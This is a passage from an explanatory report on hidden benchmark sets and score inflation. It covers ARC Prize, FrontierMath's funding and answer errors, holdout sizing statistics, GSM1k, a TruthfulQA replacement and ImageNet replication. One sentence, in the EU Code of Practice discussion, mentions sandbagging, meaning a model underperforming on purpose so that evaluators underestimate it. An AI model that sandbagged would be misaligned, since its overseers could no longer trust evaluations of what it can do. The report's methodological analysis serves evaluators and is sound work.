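The organizers added the semi-private level in mid-2024 to verify claims about commercial models without using up their private tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) explains that they chose the name because the tasks were unpublished but had been sent to commercial APIs, which created a risk of leakage. ARC Prize now requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to retain the data. The private tasks are for programs that run without calling a company's servers. According to ARC Prize's announcement, entrants in the 2025 contest saw running scores only on the semi-private set, and the organizers scored the private set once, after the contest closed. Earlier contests had given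 feedback on the same 100 private tasks for years, and repeated scores leak information even when the tasks stay secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 tasks in each of the two hidden sets of ARC-AGI-2.

The strictest level usually can't be used for the leading commercial models that most people ask about, because their developers don't hand over the model as a contest entrant hands over a program. The best-known scores therefore come from the semi-private set, and their soundness depends partly on a company's promise to delete the tasks it received, which an outsider can't easily check. The keeper could look for a leak by running the same model on the private set, where a clearly lower score would be suspicious. But this would send the private tasks to the same servers, so the keeper could do it only once before the private set became semi-private too.

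Some keepers release the questions and hold back only the answers. This protects less than it seems to, because a developer can pay experts to answer the questions, or have a model try each one many times and train on its most common answer. For very hard questions this used to be expensive and unreliable, but it gets easier as models improve.

### How many hidden items

Every hidden item costs money, and teams are tempted to hold back a small set, perhaps a tenth of what they publish. Such a set can catch only gross inflation. The gap between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because chance affects both. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers on the public and the hidden set, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of items, the standard error of the gap is

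√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin on either side. The table shows this margin for a model that scores about 80% on both sets.

| Public items | Hidden items | Margin on the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | ±12 |
| 500 | 100 | ±9 |
| 500 | 200 | ±7 |
| 275 | 275 | ±7 |
| 500 | 500 | ±5 |
| 500 | 2,000 | ±4 |

With 500 public and 50 hidden items, the hidden score could come out 10 points lower than the public score by chance alone. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of hidden items. Dividing the same 550 items evenly would cut the margin of error on the difference from 12 points to 7 without anyone having to write more items. Beyond an even split, adding hidden items helps less and less, because the uncertainty in the public score remains. With 500 public items, the margin can't fall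 below about 3.5 points, however large the hidden set is.

A margin describes a gap after the test. When planning a test, it is more useful to ask how many items would reliably reveal a gap of a given size. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on the public set and 72% on fresh items. The evaluator wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The number of items needed in each set is

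*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 72%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3616 / 0.0064, or about 440 items in each set. The size of the fall matters most, since the formula divides by its square. To detect a fall from 80% to 76%, the evaluator would need about 1,700 items in each set. With 500 public and 50 hidden items, the true fall would have to be about 20 percentage points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

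An evaluator who decides beforehand to test only for a drop in score can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and use about 350 items per set. Running the model several times on each item also helps a little by averaging out the randomness in its answers, but it doesn't reduce chance differences in which items ended up in which set. The formula also assumes that items are independent, so ten questions about one passage count as fewer than ten items.

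Published claims about small gaps often don't account for this arithmetic. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, and concludes that the gap of about 3 points suggests limited overfitting. With 120 tasks on each side, the margin of error on the gap is 11 points. The true gap could be as large as 14 points, or there could be no gap, or the semi-private tasks could have suited the system better. The system also scored 94.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks its developers had not used in the design. This is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't narrow the range for ARC-AGI-2.

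### FrontierMath and the developer who paid for the test

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Such problems are expensive to commission, and OpenAI paid for them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing when it published the statement. OpenAI would receive the problems in that set but not the solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

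These terms became known late. The contract also barred Epoch from naming its sponsor without permission, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's support until around the time OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on it. The disclosure didn't explain who could read the problems. In comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said that a verbal agreement ruled out training on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but added in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *openai quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch could not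 vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can keep a promise not to train on them and still benefit from access. Its engineers can see which fields the problems come from and what form the answers take, and they can use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Competitors who have never seen the problems can't do any of this, so their models don't compete with OpenAI's on equal terms, even if nobody trains on the problems.

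Outsiders also struggled to interpret differences between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible causes, none of which involves access to solutions. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and it may have tested on a different selection of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

Later results allow a rough check. FrontierMath has three ordinary tiers and a harder Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. Before the correction of June 2026, described below, OpenAI held all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI also held 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and that only Epoch had the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the scores of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, on each part.

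| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI had the solutions | OpenAI did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3 the gap is 10 points and the formula gives a margin of 15, so the result is consistent with anything from no advantage to an advantage of 25 points. In Tier 4 the gap is 30 points in the opposite direction, with the model doing better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. The formula gives a margin of 27 points there, which would make the difference significant, but it is unreliable for sets this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, which is consistent with Epoch's finding.

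These figures are best read as providing no evidence of inflation, but they couldn't have revealed a moderate amount of it. A larger holdout would have helped, but the whole of FrontierMath is smaller than the 440 items per set needed in the earlier example. With problems this expensive, a holdout can guard against a developer who memorizes the solutions and scores 90%, but it can't settle a dispute over 5 points.

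### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

Mistakes in a hidden test can last for years because it has fewer readers than a public test to find and report them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the set, and on June 12 Epoch released a second version, described in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public.

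Experts had written and vetted these problems, and companies had been quoting scores on them for a year and a half. An error doesn't always mean a wrong answer key, and some flawed problems may not have lowered any model's score. But scores on the first version aren't comparable with scores on the second, so a rise between the two isn't evidence of progress.

Wrong answer keys can also make a public score look inflated. Suppose a test is split at random into a public and a hidden set, and 10% of the answer keys in each are wrong. Readers report the mistakes in the public set and the team corrects them, but the mistakes in the hidden set remain. A model that solves 80% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key now scores 80% on the public set and 72% on the hidden one. This is the same drop as in the earlier example, but here the developer has done nothing wrong. Before an evaluator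 accuses a developer, someone should check the hidden items the model got wrong as carefully as readers have checked the public ones.

Even a published test can have flaws that nobody finds until models are good enough to run into them. In CORE-Bench Hard, a model has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read records of the best models' attempts at this test. Among 45 tasks, they found 15 with errors, such as wrong reference answers or faulty grading, and 20 with shortcuts, such as a file from which a model could copy the result instead of computing it. Weaker models had rarely got far enough to encounter either kind of problem. Whoever keeps a hidden test therefore has to recheck it as models improve, even if reviewers approved every item at the start.

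The keeper can let outsiders check a test set without publishing all of it. One way is to publish a random sample. If 42% of a test's problems have errors, the chance that twelve problems drawn at random are all sound is about 1 in 700, so even a sample that small would expose such a high error rate if people worked through it. The keeper can also have outside experts solve a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing the answer key, and publish how often their answers differ from it. Experts can catch weaknesses that a problem's author missed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

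Each additional reader, human or AI, is another possible leak. A keeper who asks a commercial model to look for mistakes sends the items to a developer's servers, so the review needs either a model running on the keeper's own machines or the same data-retention agreement as a test run. For FrontierMath, Epoch needs OpenAI's permission to share the commissioned problems with outside reviewers, which gives OpenAI, as the sponsor, some control over who may look for errors.

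A keeper can also show that it hasn't changed a test after seeing the results. On the first day, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the items (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character), and it releases the items when it retires them. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the items are the original ones. Outsiders can also check whether the answers are correct, which the hash doesn't show, and judge how far to trust older scores.

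### Who should keep the items

The FrontierMath contract suggests several questions to ask about any keeper: who paid for the items, who owns them, whether any developer can read them, whether the keeper may publish a bad result without asking permission, and whether it must keep any of this confidential. The freedom to publish results is the most important of these, and Epoch had it, but its terms failed on access and disclosure.

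A developer can keep a hidden set itself by separating the team that holds it from the people who train models. This is useful for its own engineering, but outsiders have to trust that the teams really are separate. An auditor is more independent, though if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a strict one may lose the next contract. A public institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it often depends on them for access, as in the NIST programme, for which developers volunteer their models. Institutes that test for dangerous abilities may have good reasons to keep even the topics of their questions secret, which leaves outsiders with very little to check.

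It would help if a keeper could insist on testing a model, and the EU's AI Act partly provides for this. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. It also allows the European Commission, in certain cases, to demand access to such a model and evaluate it itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

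The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to run scientifically rigorous evaluations, which it defines as having internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Signatories must also elicit a model's capabilities well enough to reduce the risk of underestimating them, including because of sandbagging. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

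The code does not specify how many items must be hidden or who must keep them. A test on leaked questions would fall short of the code's standard of rigour, but the failure would go undetected unless someone noticed the leak. An evaluator can be entirely independent of the developer and still use questions that the developer has read, so a reader of a compliance report should look for a statement of who had access to the items as well as the evaluator's name.

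### Whether hidden tests stay useful for longer

Keeping items secret does not seem to make a test last longer, though test creators often hope it will. The best evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (ICML, 2026), in which Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found that those with private test data were no less saturated than public ones. They advise creators not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

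Saturation here means that a test can no longer rank the best models, because their scores lie close together near the highest level any model has reached. Akhtar and colleagues measure it with an index. They take the score of the best model, *s*₁, and of the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the difference by its standard error, which they calculate with the formula for a gap given above. The index is

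*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error.

The measure is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when their scores are clearly apart. The paper counts a test as highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 tests reached that level.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself. Some of the benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items, and the ordinary standard error would make almost any difference on those count as clear. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 88%. The index is calculated as if the test had 100 items, so the standard error is about 4 points and the index is 0.41, or moderate saturation. With all 10,000 items, the standard error would be about 0.4 points and the index practically zero. When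 Akhtar and colleagues tried both versions, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

The index depends on the number of items even after the square root is taken, so if two tests show the same spread among the top five models, the larger one gets the lower value by construction. This matters for another result, that larger tests are less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues name a benchmark's age and size as the two most consistent predictors of saturation. The trend with age is modest and isn't statistically significant on its own. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old are saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

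The comparison between public and private tests rests on very little data, since only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, a simple count would have missed the usual 5% threshold, because 29 of the 60 were saturated and four picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values instead of counting, which can reveal somewhat more but is still limited by the small number of private tests. The data could hardly have supported the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, so their statement that the data reject it is too strong.

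The study is also observational, so benchmarks weren't randomly assigned to be public or private. Creators may be more likely to keep a test private when they expect developers to target it heavily. If so, the private tests faced more pressure from the start, and secrecy could have slowed their saturation without the comparison showing it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't identify causes.

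Even a perfect version of the study would not show whether hiding items prevents inflated scores, because saturation and inflation are different problems. A hidden test with easy questions saturates as soon as several models can answer them, and none of their scores may be inflated. A leak can make a test look less saturated if one developer trains on the items and its model outscores the others. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar distinction when they note that saturation is welcome if it means that models have mastered the task.

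Task practice can raise every leading model's score even on a hidden test, which may help explain why secrecy gave no visible protection. Akhtar and colleagues recommend harder questions, larger sets and regular replacement, for instance by rotating hidden subsets in and out of use. They also advise creators to decide at the design stage when they will revise or retire a test.

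## Writing a matched replacement for a public test

Once a full test is on the web, an evaluator can no longer hold out a random part of it and has to write a matched replacement. Psychologists call two matched versions of a test parallel forms, and *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, counts consistency between them as one kind of reliability. An examiner can check that two forms match by giving both to the same class of pupils. An evaluator of language models can't run this check on the models under suspicion, because they may have been trained on the public test, so the evaluator needs test-takers who have seen neither form.

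The best-documented replacement is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). It mirrors GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical GSM8K problem, a man sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. By June 2024, developers had reported GSM8K scores above 95% for the best models, and many people suspected that the scores were partly due to memorization.

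### How the writers worked

Scale AI, the data company behind GSM1k, hired writers in the United States at $20 to $25 an hour. Each writer was given a required number of steps and three GSM8K problems that took about that many to solve, then wrote a new problem with the required number. The team requested short and long problems in the proportions it had estimated for GSM8K. The estimate was rough because it came from counting the calculator marks in GSM8K's published solutions, which don't all follow the same format. Also, a problem with more steps isn't always harder.

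Writers could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and each answer had to be a positive whole number. They couldn't paraphrase the examples or set two problems in the same situation. They also couldn't use chatbots, which might have reproduced problems from their training data, including those in GSM8K.

Trusted annotators reviewed the drafts, and then a separate group solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this second solve, so a third failed even though the problems needed only school arithmetic. A quality audit reduced the set to 1,375. The remaining problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team discarded another 170 to match the two distributions of answer size as closely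 as it could, leaving 1,205. The project paid its annotators about $180,000, including for the checks described below, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set.

Solving the new questions a second time can make the match worse, because it can leave the replacement with fewer wrong answers in its key than the original. Zhang and colleagues mention that a few GSM8K answers aren't positive whole numbers, and these are probably mistakes. If the original does have more wrong answers, a model that has seen neither test will score slightly higher on the replacement, and this will hide some of the inflation in other models' public scores.

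### Checking that the two tests are equally hard

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks after the problems were finished. In one, 19 annotators who hadn't written any of the problems looked at sets of five, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for picking out the GSM1k problem. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the result is compatible with chance. If annotators recognized some GSM1k problems at sight and guessed at the rest, they probably recognized no more than about 5%. Problems that look alike can still differ in difficulty, so this check doesn't show that the two tests are equally hard.

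Another check measured difficulty directly by having fourteen annotators solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, with pay that depended on the number solved. They averaged 4.07 problems on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, with standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, perhaps slightly easier, and that greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in a model's score on GSM1k.

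With so few people, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Equivalence testing suits the question better. The team first decides how large a difference it can ignore, then runs two one-sided tests to rule out that the new set is harder or easier by more than that amount. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) uses this method to compare SAT questions with questions written by language models. For the timed GSM1k figures, the method gives a range from about 0.4 fewer problems solved to almost 1 more, if the two rounds are treated as independent. The team could therefore have claimed equivalence only if it was willing to ignore a difference of nearly one problem in four.

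The remaining check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which couldn't have read GSM8K because their training text was collected before 2021. (GPT-NeoX-20B itself came out in 2022, after GSM8K.) Zhang and colleagues found minimal difference between these models' scores on the two tests. In principle, this is the most relevant check, because tests that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for models. In practice, models of that age solve very few arithmetic word problems, and if a model scores near zero on two tests, they will seem equally hard almost regardless of their content.

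### What the scores showed

Each prompt on both tests included five worked examples from GSM8K's training split before the question. In the final version of the study, the largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. An earlier version reported 13, and *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) still quotes that figure. The formula for the gap between two sets gives a margin of chance of about 3 points for a model that scores around 80%, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8.

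The drops were concentrated in certain model families. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k, whatever its size or version. A pattern across a whole family is harder to attribute to chance than one model's result. These models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but solved more than half of its problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

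*Excess Separability* (2026) objects that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores is equally consistent with memorization, imperfect matching, some unmeasured extra difficulty in GSM1k, or habits that a model has fitted to GSM8K's surface conventions. The differences between models weaken part of this objection. A test that was simply harder should lower the scores of all models of similar ability, but models with similar GSM8K scores fell by very different amounts, and several Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Fitted habits could still explain the gap.

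To look for memorization, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, averaged per character, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has read before. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score on the replacement test. The paper is inconsistent about the strength of this link. The abstract gives Spearman's r² as 0.36, while the body gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which would make r² only about 0.13. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.29. Tau is usually about two thirds of Spearman's correlation, so this value fits the body's weaker correlation better.

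Some models also break the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest falls in score, but it assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K's reasoning without the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, but their scores hardly fell. Their public training data contains a very small number of GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some developers may have inflated their scores by collecting data similar to GSM8K or by using GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model.

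The leading models of 2024, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop in score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have read the old ones, or that their developers may have taken more care to keep the test out of the training data. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

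Memorizing an answer doesn't raise a model's score if the model would have got the question right anyway. A model that can solve 95% of GSM8K unaided would gain at most 5 points from memorizing the whole test, and about 2.5 points from memorizing half of it, which is too little for GSM1k to detect. If a strong model scores about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, its GSM8K score is roughly right for that kind of problem, but this is weak evidence that the developer kept the test out of the training data.

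### Stricter checks on a replacement for TruthfulQA

Haimes and colleagues reached a less comfortable conclusion about commercial models. They wrote a replacement, which they call a retro-holdout, for part of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. A set qualified only if it passed four checks:

- Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
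- BERT, a small language model, had to be unable to tell old items from new ones after training on labelled examples.
- The average similarity in meaning between items had to be consistent with the original's.
- People shown two old items and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one.

Haimes and colleagues rewrote items until the set passed all four tests. BERT sorted 53.7% of items correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and people found the new item 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To keep the older models from scoring near zero, the team gave them worked examples and a more helpful prompt and let them choose more than one answer. This partly solves the problem that GPT-2 posed for GSM1k.

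Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models and found that some scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher and GPT-3.5 13.1 points higher, whereas OpenAI's models had hardly fallen on GSM1k. The subject may explain part of the contrast, because a model that has learned arithmetic can solve new problems, but knowing the truth about one popular misconception doesn't help much with another.

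Haimes and colleagues also applied their checks to GSM1k and found that it was too easy to distinguish from GSM8K. This weakens the reassurance from the 21.83% figure, but it doesn't show that GSM1k is harder, since two sets can differ in style and be equally hard.

The paper's claim that any statistically significant gap on its replacement test must come from some form of gaming is too strong. The older models' scores on the public test and the replacement differed by 1 to 3 points, but the stated uncertainty for two of the three models was 7 to 8 points. A real difference in difficulty of several points could therefore have gone undetected. Such a difference would still leave much of a 16-point gap unexplained, but it makes gaming a much less certain explanation for an 8-point gap. The paper's definition of gaming also includes indirect and unintended influence, so the result is not evidence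 that anyone cheated.

Some tests are impossible to match. TruthfulQA built its "adversarial" questions by discarding those that a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly. Writing more would require the same filter, but that model is no longer available. Haimes and colleagues therefore replaced only the non-adversarial questions in the misconceptions category. A test creator who expects to need a replacement should keep a copy of every model used to select items, or write the spare items at the start.

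### How a careful replacement can be harder by accident

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built replacements for two image-recognition tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, before anyone had done so for language-model tests. In both, a model has to name the object in a photograph. Researchers had tuned their models on these tests for about a decade, so a large selection gain seemed likely. The team repeated the original procedures as closely as possible, matching the websites, the period of the photographs and the instructions to annotators. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

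Every model was less accurate on the new test, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking barely changed, and the better models tended to lose fewer points. Recht and colleagues separated the drop into the effects of tuning on the old test, differences between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point. Later models lost less than earlier ones. If tuning were the main cause, they should have lost more, because their developers had inherited more years of tuning on the same test. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though annotators had judged them by the same measure as the old ones.

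Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a likely reason in the way the images were matched. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten annotators per image whether it showed the object in its label. They called the share who said yes the selection frequency, and chose new images so that its distribution matched ImageNet's. Ten answers give a noisy estimate of this frequency. The new images came from a pool of search results that mostly fit their labels less well than ImageNet's images did, so when an image from this pool had a high measured frequency, the measurement was often too high by chance. This was less likely for an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency.

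Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps only those that land heads every time, the kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones but still have only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. In their simplified model of the image selection, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the replacement follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool, where *n* is the number of annotators per image and α and β describe how quality varies in the pool. With *n* = 10 and α = β = 2, almost 30% of the replacement would be no better than the pool.

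Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new annotators about each image and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they attributed all but 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy to this difference.

The same thing can happen with written questions. A team might write 2,000 problems, have five people attempt each one, and keep those whose solve rates match the original test's. If the drafts are harder on average than the original, the problems the team keeps will be harder than they seem. To check for this, the team needs to measure the solve rates of the selected problems again with different people, because the solve rates it used to select them will always match. GSM1k was less exposed to this error because its final selection used the size of the answer, which anyone can read exactly.

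### Correcting the fall with a clean model

An evaluator can estimate a leftover difference in difficulty by giving both tests to a model known to be clean, meaning one that can't have seen the public test, and subtracting its fall from the suspect's:

unexplained fall = (suspect's public score − its replacement score) − (clean model's public score − its replacement score)

In an illustrative case, a suspect model falls from 88% to 80% and a clean model falls from 50% to 49%. The unexplained fall is 8 − 1 = 7 points. Chance now affects four scores instead of two. If each test has 1,000 items and the scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 7 points is a little over 5. Most of that comes from the clean model, because scores near 50% are the most uncertain. The margin may be smaller in practice, since both models take the same items.

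The subtraction assumes that a difference in difficulty changes both models' scores by the same number of points, but scores of 50% and 88% depend on different items. Suppose each test has 100 items of three kinds, in the illustrative numbers below, and no items have leaked.

| Kind of item | Which model solves it | Public test | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Both | 50 | 49 |
| Medium | Only the stronger one | 38 | 31 |
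| Hard | Neither | 12 | 20 |

The weaker model falls from 50 to 49 and the stronger one from 88 to 80, exactly as before. The correction again gives 7 points, all of which come from the extra hard items. The weaker model could not have solved those items in either test, so its scores are a poor measure of how the tests differ in their hardest items.

The error can also go the other way. On CIFAR-10, one of the older models that Recht and colleagues tested fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Subtracting the older model's 11-point fall from the best model's 2.9-point fall would leave an unexplained fall of about −8 points, as if practice on the old test had made the best model worse at it. Across all the models, the new CIFAR-10 score was about 1.69 times the old score minus 72.7, so the expected fall shrinks from about 12 points at 88% to about 5 at 98%. On ImageNet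 the slope was 1.11, so the fall depended much less on accuracy. An evaluator can't know the slope in advance or estimate it from one clean model.

Several reference models at different levels of accuracy can show how much of the gap between a model's scores on two tests comes from a difference in difficulty. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) tests a set of reference models on both the public test and a second test, and fits a curve that predicts the public score from the second score. The suspect model's inflation is its actual public score minus the score the curve predicts. In the paper's example, the suspect scores 60% on the second test and 72% on the public one. Reference models that score 60% on the second test score about 37% on the public one, so the suspect's public score is inflated by about 35 points. Subtracting the suspect's second score from its public score would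 give only 12. To get a margin of error, *ConStat* repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of both the items and the reference models.

They tried this on models that they had contaminated on purpose. When testing for gains that fail to carry over to new items of the same kind, their method detected 98% of the contaminated models, compared with 71% for the best rival method. As a correction, the method has two weaknesses. First, nobody can guarantee that the reference models are clean, and if all of them gained from the same leak, the curve includes that gain and the suspect model looks normal. Second, the curve is least reliable at its upper end, where the newest models are. A model that scores higher than every reference model has no comparison, and it is often the one whose score people most want to check.

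The safest choice is a clean model about as accurate as the suspect model. Older models are rarely accurate enough, although worked examples and a better prompt can raise their scores somewhat. A model whose developer publishes all its training data can be a better candidate, if someone has searched the data for close equivalents of the test questions as well as exact copies. If evaluators can't find such a model, they should report both the raw and the corrected fall in score and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

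### What is left for the models of 2025 and 2026

Neither GSM1k nor the TruthfulQA replacement is much use for today's models. Haimes and colleagues vouch for their TruthfulQA replacement only with models whose training data ends before January 2024, because parts of the set appeared on the web at that point. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k once three unrelated open models reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI's *Math*, the page of GSM1k rankings, lists them as retired in January 2025. The newest models there date from August 2024, and the best score is 96.6%. The problems are now on the web in Scale AI's *gsm1k*, a Hugging Face dataset.

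Scale AI planned the release, which lets outsiders check the problems. It had also prepared for an earlier leak through the servers of the companies whose models it tested. It kept a few problems that had passed every check out of GSM1k. If a model had done clearly better on GSM1k than on this reserve, the difference would have revealed a leak, but only a large one, since the reserve was small.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable replacement with results for models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which compares scores on 89 programming tasks from a public test with scores on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both falls are larger than any on GSM1k, but a changed requirement can make a task harder even for a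 model that was not trained on the original. Without such a model's results on both versions, the falls of 13 and 16 points are at best a rough guide to how much the public scores are inflated.

The same study suggests that GSM8K still needs a replacement. The study let four recent base models (models that haven't yet gone through post-training) keep writing after they had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems in full, with their answers, while the other three reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. ERNIE scores 91.2% on GSM8K under normal testing. To learn how many of those problems it could solve without having seen them, someone would have to write another hidden set, because GSM1k may well have been in its training data too.

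## Rewording and altering test items

Each GSM1k problem cost about $150 to produce. Editing existing problems is much cheaper, and it lets an evaluator compare a model's answers to each new item and its original. But an edit meant to make an item less familiar can also make it harder, and the risk grows as the edits become more extensive.

### One problem, edited five ways

This multiple-choice problem is made up for illustration: "Maya buys 3 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 8 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The options are A) 20, B) 28, C) 36 and D) 44, and the correct answer is B. The table lists five edits, from shallowest to deepest.

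| Edit | The edited problem | Answer | What a fall in score may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Maya's brother takes 8 pencils from the 3 boxes she has just bought, each of which held 12. How many remain?" | 28 | The model relied on the exact text, or it misreads some phrasings |
| Shuffled options | The same text, with 28 moved from B to D | 28 (D) | It memorized the letter, or it favours certain positions |
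| New names | "Tomás buys 3 crates of melons with 12 melons in each crate. He gives 8 melons to his neighbour. How many melons does he have left?" | 28 | It tied the answer to the story |
| New numbers | "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 15 pencils in each box. She gives 7 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" | 53 | It memorized the answer or the worked calculation, or it struggles with the new arithmetic |
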